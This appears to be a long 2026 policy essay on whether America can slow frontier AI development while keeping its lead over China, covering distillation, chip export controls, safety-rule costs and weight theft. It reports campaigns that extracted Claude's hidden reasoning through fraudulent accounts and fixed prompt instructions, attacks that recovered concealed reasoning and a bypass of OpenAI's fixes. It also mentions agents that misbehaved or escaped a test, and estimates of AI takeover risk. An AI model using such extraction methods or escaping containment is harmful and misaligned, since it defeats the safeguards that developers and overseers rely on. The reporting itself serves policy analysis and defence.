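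The result depends heavily on the compute ratio used in the first step. At 10 to 1, compute would explain a lead of about 10.8 months. At 5 to 1, it would explain only 7.5, and distillation would have to account for just one month. IFP is right to use the ratio between laboratories, since they train the models, but an error in that ratio would affect every later step. The estimate for drafting also depends on the size of the real lead. If American companies are nine months ahead once we count their unreleased models, drafting has reduced the lead by four months rather than 6.5.

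The evidence for the third step is thin. In one experiment, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples that its strongest model had produced. The small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%, according to the Hindustan Times. This shows that distillation can work very well, but training a small model on the output of a much stronger one is an easy case. A company that wants to match the frontier needs far more data, and its own model may already be nearly as good as the one it is copying.

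There are still good reasons to think the effect is large. American companies now spend more than half of their compute on reinforcement learning and related methods, in which a model tries a task repeatedly and learns from what works. A company that distils the finished model benefits from the successful attempts without paying for the failures. CNAS (2026) points out that distillation also uses American computers to generate the training data, which frees Chinese chips for other work. Once one Chinese company has copied an ability, others can copy it from that company. Chinese companies are distilling American models on a large scale. Anthropic reported in September that five of them had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

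Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation, which is close to IFP's estimate. But few such estimates exist, and they rely on the same scarce evidence. ChinaTalk suspects that drafting as a whole is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months, because IFP's figure leaves out second-hand data, theft and leaked ideas.

Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, strongly disagrees with the claim that most Chinese progress depends on distillation. He accepts that data from a frontier model gives a new model a very good start in learning to reason, but he thinks Chinese companies are mainly driving their own progress. These companies have made discoveries too. Chan describes how DeepSeek reduced the computation and memory a model needs, using a method that other Chinese companies then adopted. Moonshot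 designed a model that can handle up to a million tokens (pieces of text) at once with much less computation and memory.

ChinaTalk replies that there is little reason to expect companies with less compute for experiments to find better methods faster. American companies can also use the methods that Chinese companies discover. This seems right. Chinese efficiency gains can be important, but they explain why China is closer to the frontier than its chips would suggest only if Chinese companies find more of them than American companies do or keep them secret for longer. But this doesn't show that distillation is the explanation, because Chinese companies might instead devote more of their limited compute to their best models.

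ByteDance may soon provide a better test of IFP's estimate, because its founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he reportedly wanted to avoid angering the White House, and also thought that copying Claude could help ByteDance close the gap but would rarely let it pull ahead. If ByteDance keeps up with Chinese rivals that still distil, IFP's estimate is probably too high. If it falls several months behind them, the estimate will be much more convincing, especially since ByteDance is far richer than startups such as DeepSeek and Moonshot.

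## How much of the lead would an American slowdown cost?

The formula for version A assumes that China would continue at full speed whatever America did. But Chinese companies advance partly by copying American ones, so an American slowdown would also leave them with less to copy. In an example with invented numbers, a follower is seven months behind when the leader halves its pace for 12 months. The leader makes only six months' worth of normal progress in that time.

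| Share of the follower's progress that comes from drafting | Follower's progress over the year | Gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 1 month |
| Half | 9 months | 4 months |
| All | 6 months | 7 months |

The figures are in months of normal progress, meaning what the leader achieves in a month at full speed. In the middle row, the half of the follower's progress that comes from its own research continues as before, and the drafted half slows down as much as the leader does. If the leader runs at a fraction *s* of its normal speed for *T* months, and a share *d* of the follower's progress comes from drafting, the slowdown costs

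(1 − *s*) × (1 − *d*) × *T* months of lead.

The same slowdown could therefore cost nearly all of the lead or none of it.

### How much China depends on American progress

IFP estimates that distillation lets China make up about half of the 13-month lead that America would otherwise get from its extra compute. This is separate from the one-half in the middle row, because it measures how far behind China is, not how much slower China would move without new American models.

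Suppose America spends a year at half speed while China's own research continues at full speed. America's lead from compute would fall from 13 months to seven. If distillation still closed half of that lead, the actual lead would fall from 6.5 months to 3.5. If distillation instead closed the same 6.5 months as before, the actual lead would fall to half a month.

The essay *America First* points out that some people hold two beliefs that are hard to reconcile: that China would overtake America if America slowed down, and that Chinese companies progress by copying American models. If the second belief is mostly true, an American slowdown might slow China too, even without a treaty. The author calls this speculation and would like someone to measure how much each new foreign model depends on American ones.

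If America halted completely, China would probably need about a year to catch up. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the American lead at four to eight months, but gives this longer estimate for a halt because so much Chinese progress comes from distilling American models and borrowing American methods.

A different kind of evidence gives a similar answer. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at how quickly the compute needed to reach an existing level of ability falls. Its best guess for the coming year is a twentyfold fall. If a Chinese laboratory has a sixteenth of an American one's compute, it could match a frozen American frontier after

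log 16 / log 20 ≈ 0.93 years,

or about 11 months. But the range around MIRI's guess runs from twofold to 200-fold, which would mean anything from four years to six months. Some of the past fall in costs presumably came from drafting too, so costs might fall more slowly during a halt.

### Limits on research and delays to release

How much of its lead America would lose depends largely on what it slows down. ChinaTalk compares limits on companies' research resources with longer delays before model releases. It concludes that slowing down is more compatible with keeping the lead than many people think, which strengthens the case for regulating AI without waiting for an agreement with China.

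The limits might restrict the compute that companies use for research, or their use of AI to automate it. ChinaTalk expects such limits to erase much of the American lead, but probably not all of it. Each step up in ability takes several times more compute than the last, so a company that gives up a large share of its compute falls behind less than one might expect.

IFP's figures allow a rough estimate. If each doubling of compute adds about three and a quarter months to the lead, cutting American laboratories' compute by three quarters would shorten the lead that compute provides from 13 months to 6.5. If distillation still erased half of that lead, the actual lead would fall from 6.5 months to 3.25. America would lose half its lead but would still be ahead, even after such a large cut.

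Delaying releases doesn't slow American research, but it could slow China's progress. Suppose American companies' public models are seven months ahead of China's and their best unreleased models are nine months ahead. The companies then delay every new release by another six months. If Chinese companies learn nothing from American models, they stay nine months behind the best American model. If they depend on American models completely, they eventually fall 15 months behind, because every model they copy is six months older. In both cases, America keeps a lead of at least nine months. According to ChinaTalk, delays would probably preserve America's lead and might widen it.

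But the lead might appear to shrink. If Chinese companies didn't depend on American models at all, the gap between public models would fall from seven months to one. Politicians who judged the race by released models could easily conclude that America was losing it and demand an end to the delays.

Delays would be most useful where China copies most, which seems to be in coding. In the distillation campaigns that Anthropic described in February 2026, MiniMax made about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges and concentrated on models that write software by themselves. AI research is mostly software work, so a delay would withhold from China the ability that matters most for recursive self-improvement. Delays would not slow this work inside American companies, but ChinaTalk notes that America could combine them with limits on research.

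Companies would lose some revenue while they waited, though according to ChinaTalk their customers wouldn't necessarily switch to Chinese models. Companies rely on money from customers and investors to buy chips, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI. A long delay could therefore eventually reduce the compute advantage that would let the US slow down and stay ahead.

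### What a compute advantage could buy

The version of pacing in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (Parrack, 2026) avoids this problem because companies would limit their research but keep selling AI. The article summarises Parrack's work for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. He assumes that pacing would improve safety and considers only whether America could do it and stay ahead of China. He thinks it could, because its advantage in compute is worth more than its models' lead of a few months.

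Parrack estimates that America has nine times as much AI compute as China, and that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. He estimates that the American laboratory would work about 1.9 times as fast if both had equally capable models. The gain in speed is smaller than the compute advantage because a laboratory with more chips can run more experiments at once, but some experiments have to wait for the results of others. If research speed grew with the square root of compute, the figure would be almost the same, at about 1.87.

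On that rule, an American laboratory could match its Chinese counterpart's research speed with 29% of its own compute. If it used twice as much compute on research as the Chinese laboratory, it could work about 1.4 times as fast and still have 43% of its compute left for safety work and customers.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with the record, however. If American research is 1.9 times as fast, America should be pulling further ahead every year, but the gap has averaged seven months since 2023 with no clear sign of steady growth. IFP avoids the problem by treating extra compute as a head start of a fixed number of months. Parrack could answer that drafting closes the gap as fast as American research opens it. In that case, nearly half of China's speed would have to come from drafting or other advantages of following, because its own research would supply only 1/1.9, or 53%. This would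 put the real race close to the middle row of the worked example. This very rough inference suggests that a year at half speed might shorten the lead by three or four months.

Parrack calculates that America could have 17 times as much compute as China left for deployment, which means putting AI to work. If America has nine units of compute to China's one, and matches the half unit China uses for research, America has 8.5 units left and China has half a unit. If three American companies each matched all of China's research, the ratio would still be 15 to 1.

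But the ratio is so high mainly because China has given up half of its deployment. If China used a tenth of its compute for research and America matched that amount, the ratio would be just under 10 to 1. Parrack imagines America using its advantage to run several AI defenders for every AI attacker China could field. This would help if the two sides' models were about equally good, but it might not help much if only China's model could find a particular flaw, because 17 times as many weaker models could all miss it.

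The longer version, *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), considers the possibility that China pools its compute while the United States can't. This is a serious problem for Parrack's estimate of research speed. If China merged three laboratories of equal size, an American laboratory's compute advantage would shrink from 3.5-fold to about 1.2-fold, and its research would be only 8% faster. If China merged four, its research would be slightly faster than the American laboratory's. American companies would then have to pool their compute too, or lose most of their research advantage.

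Parrack also suggests that pacing might not slow a company down overall, because accidents had already set OpenAI back weeks or months by October 2026. This is plausible for a company that keeps having to stop. But better security might prevent many of these accidents without slowing research, so it isn't clear that pacing is needed to avoid the delays.

### How America might pace itself

AI Futures Project has worked out in more detail what the American government could require. It proposes starting with a temporary pause in which companies would have to use all their compute to serve customers. This would be easy to check and would keep revenue coming in, but it is meant to last only until the government has something better.

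The government could then require each company to spend, for example, 70% of its compute on customers and 25% on safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, because much research is both. AI Futures Project would therefore make companies publish the code and results of their safety research, with limited exceptions. A company that disguised capabilities research as safety research would pay for it and then have to share it with competitors. Even so, the group assumes the safety research would improve capabilities as much as another 5% of compute spent on capabilities would.

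A policy this strict could use up much of the lead. If companies now spend half of their compute on research, the rule would cut research compute to a fifth of its present level. By the same calculation as before, the lead would eventually fall from 6.5 months to about 2.7 months if China changed nothing. AI Futures Project proposes measuring models' abilities and adjusting the percentages, so the government could loosen the rule before the lead shrank that far.

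Another option is to let companies use AI in their research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. This would slow progress most when AI was speeding up research most. People who doubt that recursive self-improvement will be rapid might accept the rule, since they would expect it to slow progress only a little.

The most ambitious option is a limit on risk itself. Outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an irreversible AI takeover, and the government would set a maximum. In AI Futures Project's example, a full-speed race from AI that automates coding to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything has a 75% chance of ending in takeover. Limiting each of three companies to a risk of roughly 1% a month might reduce that to around 40% while America stayed ahead of China. These numbers are guesses, and a 40% chance of takeover is still appalling,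 but they show how little safety the group expects America to gain from its lead alone.

Anton Leicht, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, also prefers a pace of AI development that the government can change. He had argued in his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*, in March 2026 that pausing AI was bad policy and worse politics. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) writes that a country that stops may have to start again from a worse position. Pacing would let it slow down when progress threatened to overwhelm its institutions and speed up once it felt secure. His main complaint is that nobody agrees on how to do this. Opponents attack policies that supporters don't want, and supporters promise benefits that a real policy might not deliver.

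The complaint also applies to estimates of how much a slowdown would shorten the lead, because both mild and severe limits count as pacing. On IFP's figures, a rule that left companies 90% of their research compute would shorten the lead from compute by about two weeks, while one that left them 20% would shorten it by more than seven months.

### The cost of ordinary safety rules

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly require the biggest AI companies to publish safety policies, test for catastrophic dangers, report what they find and not to punish whistleblowers. Like most existing safety laws, they aren't meant to slow AI down, but critics still warn that such rules could cause the US to lose the race.

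Scott Alexander estimates the cost in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He estimates that METR has a yearly budget of $5 million and that Apollo Research, another non-profit that tests AI models, has one of $15 million. If similar tests cost a large company $25 million, and training the next major model costs at least $25 billion, testing adds at most 0.1% to the cost of training. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the total to about 1%. He allows another 1% for future rules, such as outside audits.

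Alexander then supposes that America can train a model ten times as large as China's best. After paying for safety, it could train one about 9.8 times as large, which on IFP's figures would shorten its lead by about three days. He also considers a case with ten rules, each adding 10% to costs instead of 1%. Training would then cost about 2.6 times as much, which would reduce the advantage to 3.9 to 1 and use up about four and a half months of the lead from compute. This would matter, but Alexander sees nothing on this scale in the proposals he discusses. He thinks selling China more advanced chips would do far more damage.

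Alexander is more worried about rules for people who use AI. Colorado's 2024 law requires schools, hospitals and businesses that make decisions with AI to assess whether it discriminates. He fears that such rules could discourage small organisations from using AI at all, which would hurt America in the part of the race where China hopes to do best.

Rohit Krishnan agrees with much of this but rejects the estimate of 1% to 2%. In Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, he argues that safety staff affect everyone else's work, because researchers have to consult them, wait for their approval and change their plans. Facebook's legal department, for example, has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%. He thinks the department slows the business by far more than that, although he accepts that it also prevents harm. He adds that rules tend to grow,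 as financial regulation did after the 2008 crisis.

Alexander and Krishnan disagree about how safety would affect the lead, as well as by how much. Alexander treats safety as an added expense for each model, which a company can cover with more money and chips. Krishnan thinks it slows down the people building the model, which would shrink the lead every year. If rules made American companies 10% slower and China kept going at full speed, America would lose 1.2 months of its lead a year, and a seven-month lead would last just under six years.

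Krishnan doesn't show that the drag is anywhere near 10%, and a lawyer's effect on a social media company is weak evidence about safety tests in an AI laboratory. But Alexander's figure also rests on informal conversations. The most useful evidence would be a record of how long required tests delay American models.

Krishnan also argues that the same delay could be harmless or disastrous. If progress is gradual and America keeps a large advantage in compute, safety rules for model developers would barely reduce its lead. But every month matters if AI starts to improve itself rapidly, China is close behind, and the first country to reach superintelligence wins everything. He asked Claude to simulate 1,024 combinations of such assumptions, but doesn't claim the results were accurate. The exercise mainly shows why a small percentage can't settle the argument by itself.

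### Spending the lead

Even a large lead doesn't improve safety unless someone decides to use it to slow down. Suppose America is seven months ahead and wants to stay at least three months ahead, so it can give up four months of its lead. It could then develop AI at half speed for eight months if China's progress didn't depend on American progress, or for 16 months if half of China's progress came from following America's.

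Aschenbrenner would save those months for later, when the systems are more dangerous and researchers can learn more from them. AI Futures Project is confident that America should slow down sharply once companies would rather lose all their human software engineers than stop using AI. Its members' median forecasts for when that will happen range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to slow down sharply now.

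If America waits for the right moment to slow down, that moment may never seem to come. 80,000 Hours reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has said America is only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts". A larger lead might not change this thinking. If the lead shrinks, America has no time to spare, and if it grows, racing seems to be working and there is little reason to stop.

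Qian thinks the problem is partly psychological. Many Americans remember the shock of DeepSeek's success and suspect that tests miss some hidden Chinese strength. Even when Chinese models are clearly behind, these people point to China's electricity, researchers or factories. As long as they keep counting such advantages, no lead in months will look large enough to them.

A government could make the decision to slow down easier by tying it to danger instead of the size of the lead. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues, who include researchers at IFP, propose setting thresholds for when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move resources from the riskiest research into safety or wider use of existing AI. Fist and Khan's group also wants to extend America's lead to buy more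 time, and isn't sure that slowing AI research this way would do more good than harm.

Thresholds could still fail, because a government can ignore its own rules. AI Futures Project warns that by the time everyone agrees AI has reached a milestone, it may already have passed more dangerous ones. The group sees this as a reason to start with modest measures now, such as requiring companies to put 5% to 20% of their compute into safety research. This would shrink the lead only slightly and give officials practice in enforcing the rules.

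Some American companies slowed down in 2026, despite the race, after their own agents misbehaved. Leicht expects governments to try pacing too, perhaps after more accidents or when policymakers start to hear about recursive self-improvement. If he is right, America will probably use its lead when policymakers are afraid, even if the extra time would be more useful earlier or later.

AI Futures Project responds to the worry about China by saying that America can speed up again if it is about to fall behind. This makes a first attempt at pacing much less risky, but America would have to notice in time. At half speed, with no drafting, it would lose half a month of lead every month. Estimates of the present gap differ by at least three months, and if officials overestimated the lead by that much, they would continue the slowdown for six months too long.

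### A rival that starts improving itself first

Recursive self-improvement could make a small mistake do much more damage. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* models AI progress after AI has taken over AI research, with compute held fixed. More chips would still allow more experiments, but a country would not need to keep adding them for recursive self-improvement to begin.

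Suppose the worked example ends with America four months ahead, and Chinese AI then takes over research and makes progress at five times the normal speed while America stays at half speed. China would catch up in less than a month. Even the full seven-month lead would last only about six and a half weeks.

A country with better models would normally reach runaway AI progress first, but it might not if a rule stopped it from using them. Under AI Futures Project's nine-month rule, American companies could at first do their research only with models at least nine months old. If Chinese companies were seven months behind and had no such rule, their newest models would be about two months better than the ones American researchers could use. America could run many more copies, and its real lead might be nine months once unreleased models are counted, which would remove the difference. But a rule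 designed to prevent runaway progress could help China get there first if the government set the waiting period longer than America's lead.

America might still recover. One reader of Krishnan's essay argued that the first country to start the process need not win, because a rival that began a few months later might improve faster. America's compute could let it do so if it lifted the limits quickly. This assumes the first country doesn't use its lead to stop everyone else. America would also need to know what Chinese companies are doing inside their laboratories, and it would find out too late if it relied on their public models.

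### When China has little left to copy

The results in the worked example are optimistic because the follower slows down when the leader does. That effect may weaken as the gap closes. A company that is nearly level with the frontier has little to gain from distillation and must work out for itself what to try next. Copying alone would therefore not put China in the lead, but an American slowdown would also slow China down less.

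In the middle row, half of the follower's progress comes from its own research. If drafting stopped and nothing replaced it, the follower would slow to half its normal speed, the same as the leader, and the gap would stop shrinking. But a company that could no longer copy would probably put more people and chips into original work. If this brought it up to three quarters of its normal speed, it would gain three months a year on a leader still moving at half speed. Drafting may account for half of Chinese progress today partly because it is cheaper than the alternatives, so losing it wouldn't necessarily halve Chinese companies' speed.

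Release delays also depend on drafting, but they are less exposed to this problem because they don't slow American research. If China stopped needing American models, release delays would no longer hold it back, but they wouldn't reduce America's real lead, whereas limits on research would continue to reduce it.

### A slowdown that lasts too long

America's advantage in compute may not last either. Alexander thinks China will probably solve its chip shortage sometime in the 2030s. On IFP's figures, a 13-month lead from a 16-to-1 compute advantage would fall to 6.5 months at 4 to 1 and just over three months at 2 to 1, before counting anything China gained by drafting. The spare compute for deployment that Parrack describes would shrink too. At 2 to 1, if China spent half its compute on research and America spent the same amount, America would have only three times as much left as China.

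A short, deep slowdown would do less damage to America's lead than a long, mild one, provided that researchers were ready to use the time. If China doesn't depend on American progress, a year at half speed and five years at 90% speed would both take six months off the lead. But the five-year slowdown would run into the early 2030s, when China might have many more chips of its own, and would give the Chinese government more time to pool its compute or decide that superintelligence was worth a national effort. AI Futures Project thinks America can gain at most a year or so by slowing down alone, whereas an international agreement could provide years and perhaps decades.

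## Can the lead be protected while development slows?

The United States could slow down on its own for longer if China found it harder to catch up. Most people who want it to slow down without waiting for a treaty therefore also want to hold China back. They would limit China's supply of chips, stop Chinese companies from distilling American models and make those models harder to steal.

In February 2025, long before he called for pacing, Amodei told ChinaTalk that a country can stay ahead by speeding up or by holding back its rival, and that speeding up leaves less time to be careful. He imagined America with a two-year lead, six months of which it might spend making its own systems safe. He admitted that the plan might be futile. The lead is now about seven months, so spending the same quarter of it on safety would give America less than two months.

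Amodei's September 2026 essay called for curbs on chip sales and distillation, a crackdown on chip smuggling, and a lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. In November he again supported export controls, writing that America should seek safety agreements with China "while also holding the line" on them.

### What the chip controls stop

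The first broad controls, in October 2022, applied to chips that exceeded limits on both computing power and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, responded with the H800, which exchanged data more slowly. Developers learned to train models on it anyway, and the government closed this loophole in 2023. In April 2025 it banned the H20, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market and which was good for running models but poor for training them.

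In 2026 the US government allowed some sales to China of a better chip, Nvidia's H200. According to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI*, approved Chinese customers can buy it if they pay a 25% surcharge, but they can't buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The first shipments went out in July to fill orders from companies including Tencent and ByteDance. Jeffrey Kessler, the official responsible for export controls, told a House committee that the quantity was "trivial". NDTV reports that Beijing has avoided H200s to develop its own chip industry.

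Kessler's answer covers only legal sales. Amodei, relying on unconfirmed figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis, told ChinaTalk that DeepSeek probably had about 50,000 chips of various kinds, including roughly 10,000 H100s that must have reached it through smugglers or a shell company. He didn't expect controls to stop purchases of that size, but he thought they could stop a company from getting a million chips, which would cost tens of billions of dollars.

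Renting is harder to stop because the chips never enter China. In 2025 Amodei was less worried about it because a data centre can cut off a customer at once, although the customer keeps any model it has already trained. A government planning a slowdown could leave the rental market open, then close it when the slowdown began. But most of these chips are in Southeast Asia, and NDTV points out that Trump's trade war alienated many of the governments whose help he would need. The administration has also held back from harsher measures against smuggling there.

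Officials keep finding new gaps. In ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, recorded in June 2026, the former White House official Chris McGuire discussed an emergency fix for a loophole involving overseas subsidiaries. Another gap, involving foundries (factories that make chips for other companies), was still open.

### Chip sales compared with safety rules

People who worry that safety rules will make America lose its lead should probably worry more about chip sales to China. On IFP's figures, a sale that doubled the compute of the top Chinese laboratories would shorten the lead that compute provides by about three and a quarter months. Scott Alexander estimated that safety rules, at 2% of training costs, would shorten it by about three days. A 2% rise in Chinese compute would have the same effect.

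The calculation also works in reverse. If America halved the compute of Chinese laboratories, for example by closing much of the rental market, its lead would eventually grow enough to offset about six and a half months of development at half speed. Distillation doesn't change this answer much, because if it continued to erase half of the lead, it would halve both the lead America gained from the controls and the lead it lost by slowing down.

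These figures don't show that the H200 sales of 2026 did much harm. If Kessler is right about the quantity, the sales may have reduced the lead less than the safety rules would. The comparison matters more for future decisions, because a single decision to sell Blackwell chips freely could reduce the lead more than years of ordinary regulation would.

### Whether controls help China's chipmakers

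Nvidia argues that every chip it can't sell in China creates demand for Huawei, its main Chinese competitor. Huawei can use the revenue from those sales to improve its chips, and Chinese programmers get used to writing software for them. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, written in mid-2025, describes Huawei's effort to rebuild the whole chip supply chain inside China as a sign that Washington can't stop Chinese companies from keeping pace.

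Amodei partly agrees, and told ChinaTalk that China would probably catch up on chips in 10 to 15 years. But he expected the critical period for AI to fall between 2026 and 2030, and America also restricts chipmaking machines, which slows Huawei directly. If he is right about the dates, the controls deprive China of compute when it matters most, and China's chipmakers will catch up only after that period.

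China's reluctance to buy H200s weakens Nvidia's argument that selling American chips to China would hold Huawei back. If Beijing is turning the chips down to protect Huawei's market, offering more won't help. Export controls may have contributed to this reluctance, since a country that has lost its suppliers once has good reason not to depend on them again. Lifting the controls now might not reverse it.

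People who want to slow AI development for a year or two before 2030 can accept a stronger Chinese chip industry in 2038, but that trade-off is much worse for people who think making AI safe will take decades.

Controls also do more immediate harm. The Cairo Review estimates that they have cost companies such as Nvidia, Intel and the Dutch machine maker ASML hundreds of billions of dollars, which leaves them less to spend on research. China has retaliated by restricting exports of rare earths, metals used in precision-guided missiles and drones. Under a truce in 2025, it promised to keep supplying them in return for lower American tariffs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told NDTV that American data centres also rely on many Chinese components. In a serious trade war, China could therefore slow American AI development at a time of its choosing, without any agreement on pacing.

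### How Chinese companies copied Claude

Distillation makes chip controls less effective, and Anthropic says it lets China "partially evade chip bans". Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that finding or creating good training data is now a major part of advanced AI research, so a model that can produce it on demand is valuable.

In its first big disclosure, in February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to send Claude over 16 million prompts. In June it accused Alibaba of taking 28 million responses (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). By September its count for Alibaba alone had passed 151 million. The September report, detailed in Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), named seven Chinese companies. The four companies below account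 for about 190 million exchanges.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | What Anthropic says it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Added a fixed instruction to each request to make Claude reveal its reasoning |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | Secretly passed customers' requests to Claude and showed them its answers |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Diverted requests that users of other companies' tools had sent to DeepSeek |
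| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | June to July | Used 273 rotating accounts in one operation to extract and clean up Claude's reasoning |

Some of these exchanges contained sensitive information about individuals and multinational companies, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). Moonshot's customers thought they were talking to its own model, Kimi.

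Anthropic is an interested party, since it sells the model and lobbies for tighter controls, but others have made similar accusations. Two days before the September report, the FBI and two other American security agencies named six Chinese companies that they said had been mining American models since 2024. OpenAI traced the core of a July campaign against its models to people associated with Moonshot. That campaign was much smaller, with 16,000 suspicious requests over its two busiest days. OpenAI didn't say how many had worked, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. The White House accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, but Moonshot denied that K3 came from distillation.

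The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much a company learned. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argued that DeepSeek's part in the February campaigns was probably the work of a small team and would have a negligible effect on its next model. That may not be true of July, when DeepSeek's traffic was far heavier. Anthropic may also have become better at detecting the campaigns, which would account for part of the apparent growth between February and September.

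### Whether the defences will last

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, which is especially good training data because it contains steps that the final answer leaves out. They also use classifiers to flag suspicious requests, and they check any reasoning that a customer's software sends back. ChinaTalk reports early evidence from Anthropic that these measures have cut the data distillers harvest by 90% to 99%.

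In *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, OpenAI had automated attackers try to recover reasoning that a model had produced for an earlier prompt. They succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. For reasoning about the current prompt, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

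These are large improvements if they hold up, but each company measured its own results. Anthropic's range is also wide. A 90% cut to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would leave about 15 million, nearly as many as all three companies collected in the February campaigns, while a 99% cut would leave 1.5 million. OpenAI's result means an attacker would need about 270 times as many attempts to recover the same amount of reasoning, which would be expensive and easy to notice. But the figure is an average over the attacks OpenAI tried, and a distiller needs only one new method that works. In October outside researchers disclosed that they had got past the fixes OpenAI made in August, as Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* describes. OpenAI has since fixed that flaw too.

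Anthropic expects attackers to find ways round its defences. ChinaTalk describes a large Chinese grey market that resells access to Claude through foreign proxies. Some resellers also sell their customers' prompts and Claude's answers as training data, so a laboratory that can no longer collect this data itself could buy it. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, an answer and a short summary, and other models improved dramatically when trained on these reconstructions.

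Hiding the reasoning helps least with coding, where Chinese companies seem to copy most. Claude usually edits files and runs tests on the customer's own computer, and the customer can see each step. A Chinese laboratory can train on those steps, run the code to check that it works and then use reinforcement learning to improve its own model.

OpenAI's research suggests that hidden reasoning is worth protecting. The company trained copies of one model on material from a stronger model. Some copies were given the stronger model's exact reasoning, and others only summaries of it. The copies trained on the exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests.

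The companies could block more copying by checking customers' identities strictly or by keeping their best models off the open market, but they would lose honest customers either way. The government could punish the copiers instead, and Congress is considering penalties. By September, though, the administration had declined to impose sanctions on companies caught distilling or to add them to its trade blacklist.

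Better defences would also mean losing more months of lead in a slowdown. If American companies stopped distillation completely, their lead would grow from 6.5 months towards 13, on IFP's estimate. But Chinese companies would no longer slow down when American ones did, so a year at half speed would shorten the lead by six months instead of about three. America would finish the year seven months ahead, compared with three and a half if the copying had continued. Blocking distillation would still help, but it would add only 3.5 months to the lead after the slowdown, compared with 6.5 before it. Supporters of pacing sometimes hope both to cut China off from American models and to see it slow down because it depends on them, but they can't fully count on both.

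### Stealing the model itself

Instead of distilling a model, a thief could steal its weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with enough chips can use them to run the model. A 2024 RAND report described 38 ways to steal weights and five levels of security. The highest level was meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable governments, and at the time no AI company was close to it.

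Companies have since spent heavily on cybersecurity and on programmes to catch disloyal employees, according to CNAS, which sees distillation as a way round those defences. Theft may have become harder, or distillation may just be easier than theft. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei was still asking for security standards to protect weights. The July attack on Hugging Face is also worrying, because a company that couldn't keep its own agents inside a test would probably struggle to keep out a foreign intelligence service, although the two problems need partly different defences.

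No published measure shows how well any of the laboratories would resist a state determined to steal its models, so nobody can express the risk of theft as months of lost lead. But a slowdown would make theft more damaging, because at half speed a stolen model would stay near the frontier for twice as long. Long release delays would also make theft more tempting and distillation less useful, because companies would hold unreleased models far better than anything their rivals could distil.

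A Chinese company that stole a model's weights would still need chips to run the model for many users, and more chips to train a successor. It might also be unable to repeat the work that produced the model. Chip controls would therefore remain useful after a theft, but defences against distillation would not protect a model that China already had.

Good security makes research less convenient because fewer people can see the weights or discuss the methods behind them, but this matters less to a company that has already agreed to slow down.

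### Why China sees containment

The more effective these measures are, the longer America can slow down alone, and the more they look to China like an attempt to keep it in second place. Chinese experts drew that conclusion within days of Amodei's September essay. Qi (2026) collected their views in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, published on 16 September in the Global Times, a newspaper run by the Chinese Communist Party.

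The experts argue that the American dispute over slowing down is mostly for show. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, had said that America would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. Amodei wanted to slow down but also to tighten controls on Chinese AI. The experts think both positions are meant to preserve American dominance. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead will want everyone else to slow down, but predicted that no company would really slow down itself. Li Yong, of a Chinese trade association, called the talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose enormous investments hadn't given them an overwhelming advantage.

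They are right about one of Amodei's aims, which he states openly. Their account of his motives is less convincing. He was already asking for export controls in early 2025, when he regarded DeepSeek as China's only company near the frontier, so his support for them wasn't a response to Chinese models catching up in 2026. OpenAI also temporarily paused its largest training run, contrary to Ma's prediction. Li treats the danger as a pretext but gives no reason to think it isn't real.

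But China has a reason to object even if Amodei is sincere. If America tightens its chip controls while both countries slow down, China falls further behind despite keeping its side of the bargain. The model by Roussel and colleagues also suggests that a country far behind has reason to keep racing well after the leader has reason to stop. Widening the lead could therefore make it safer for America to slow down, but also make China less likely to do the same.

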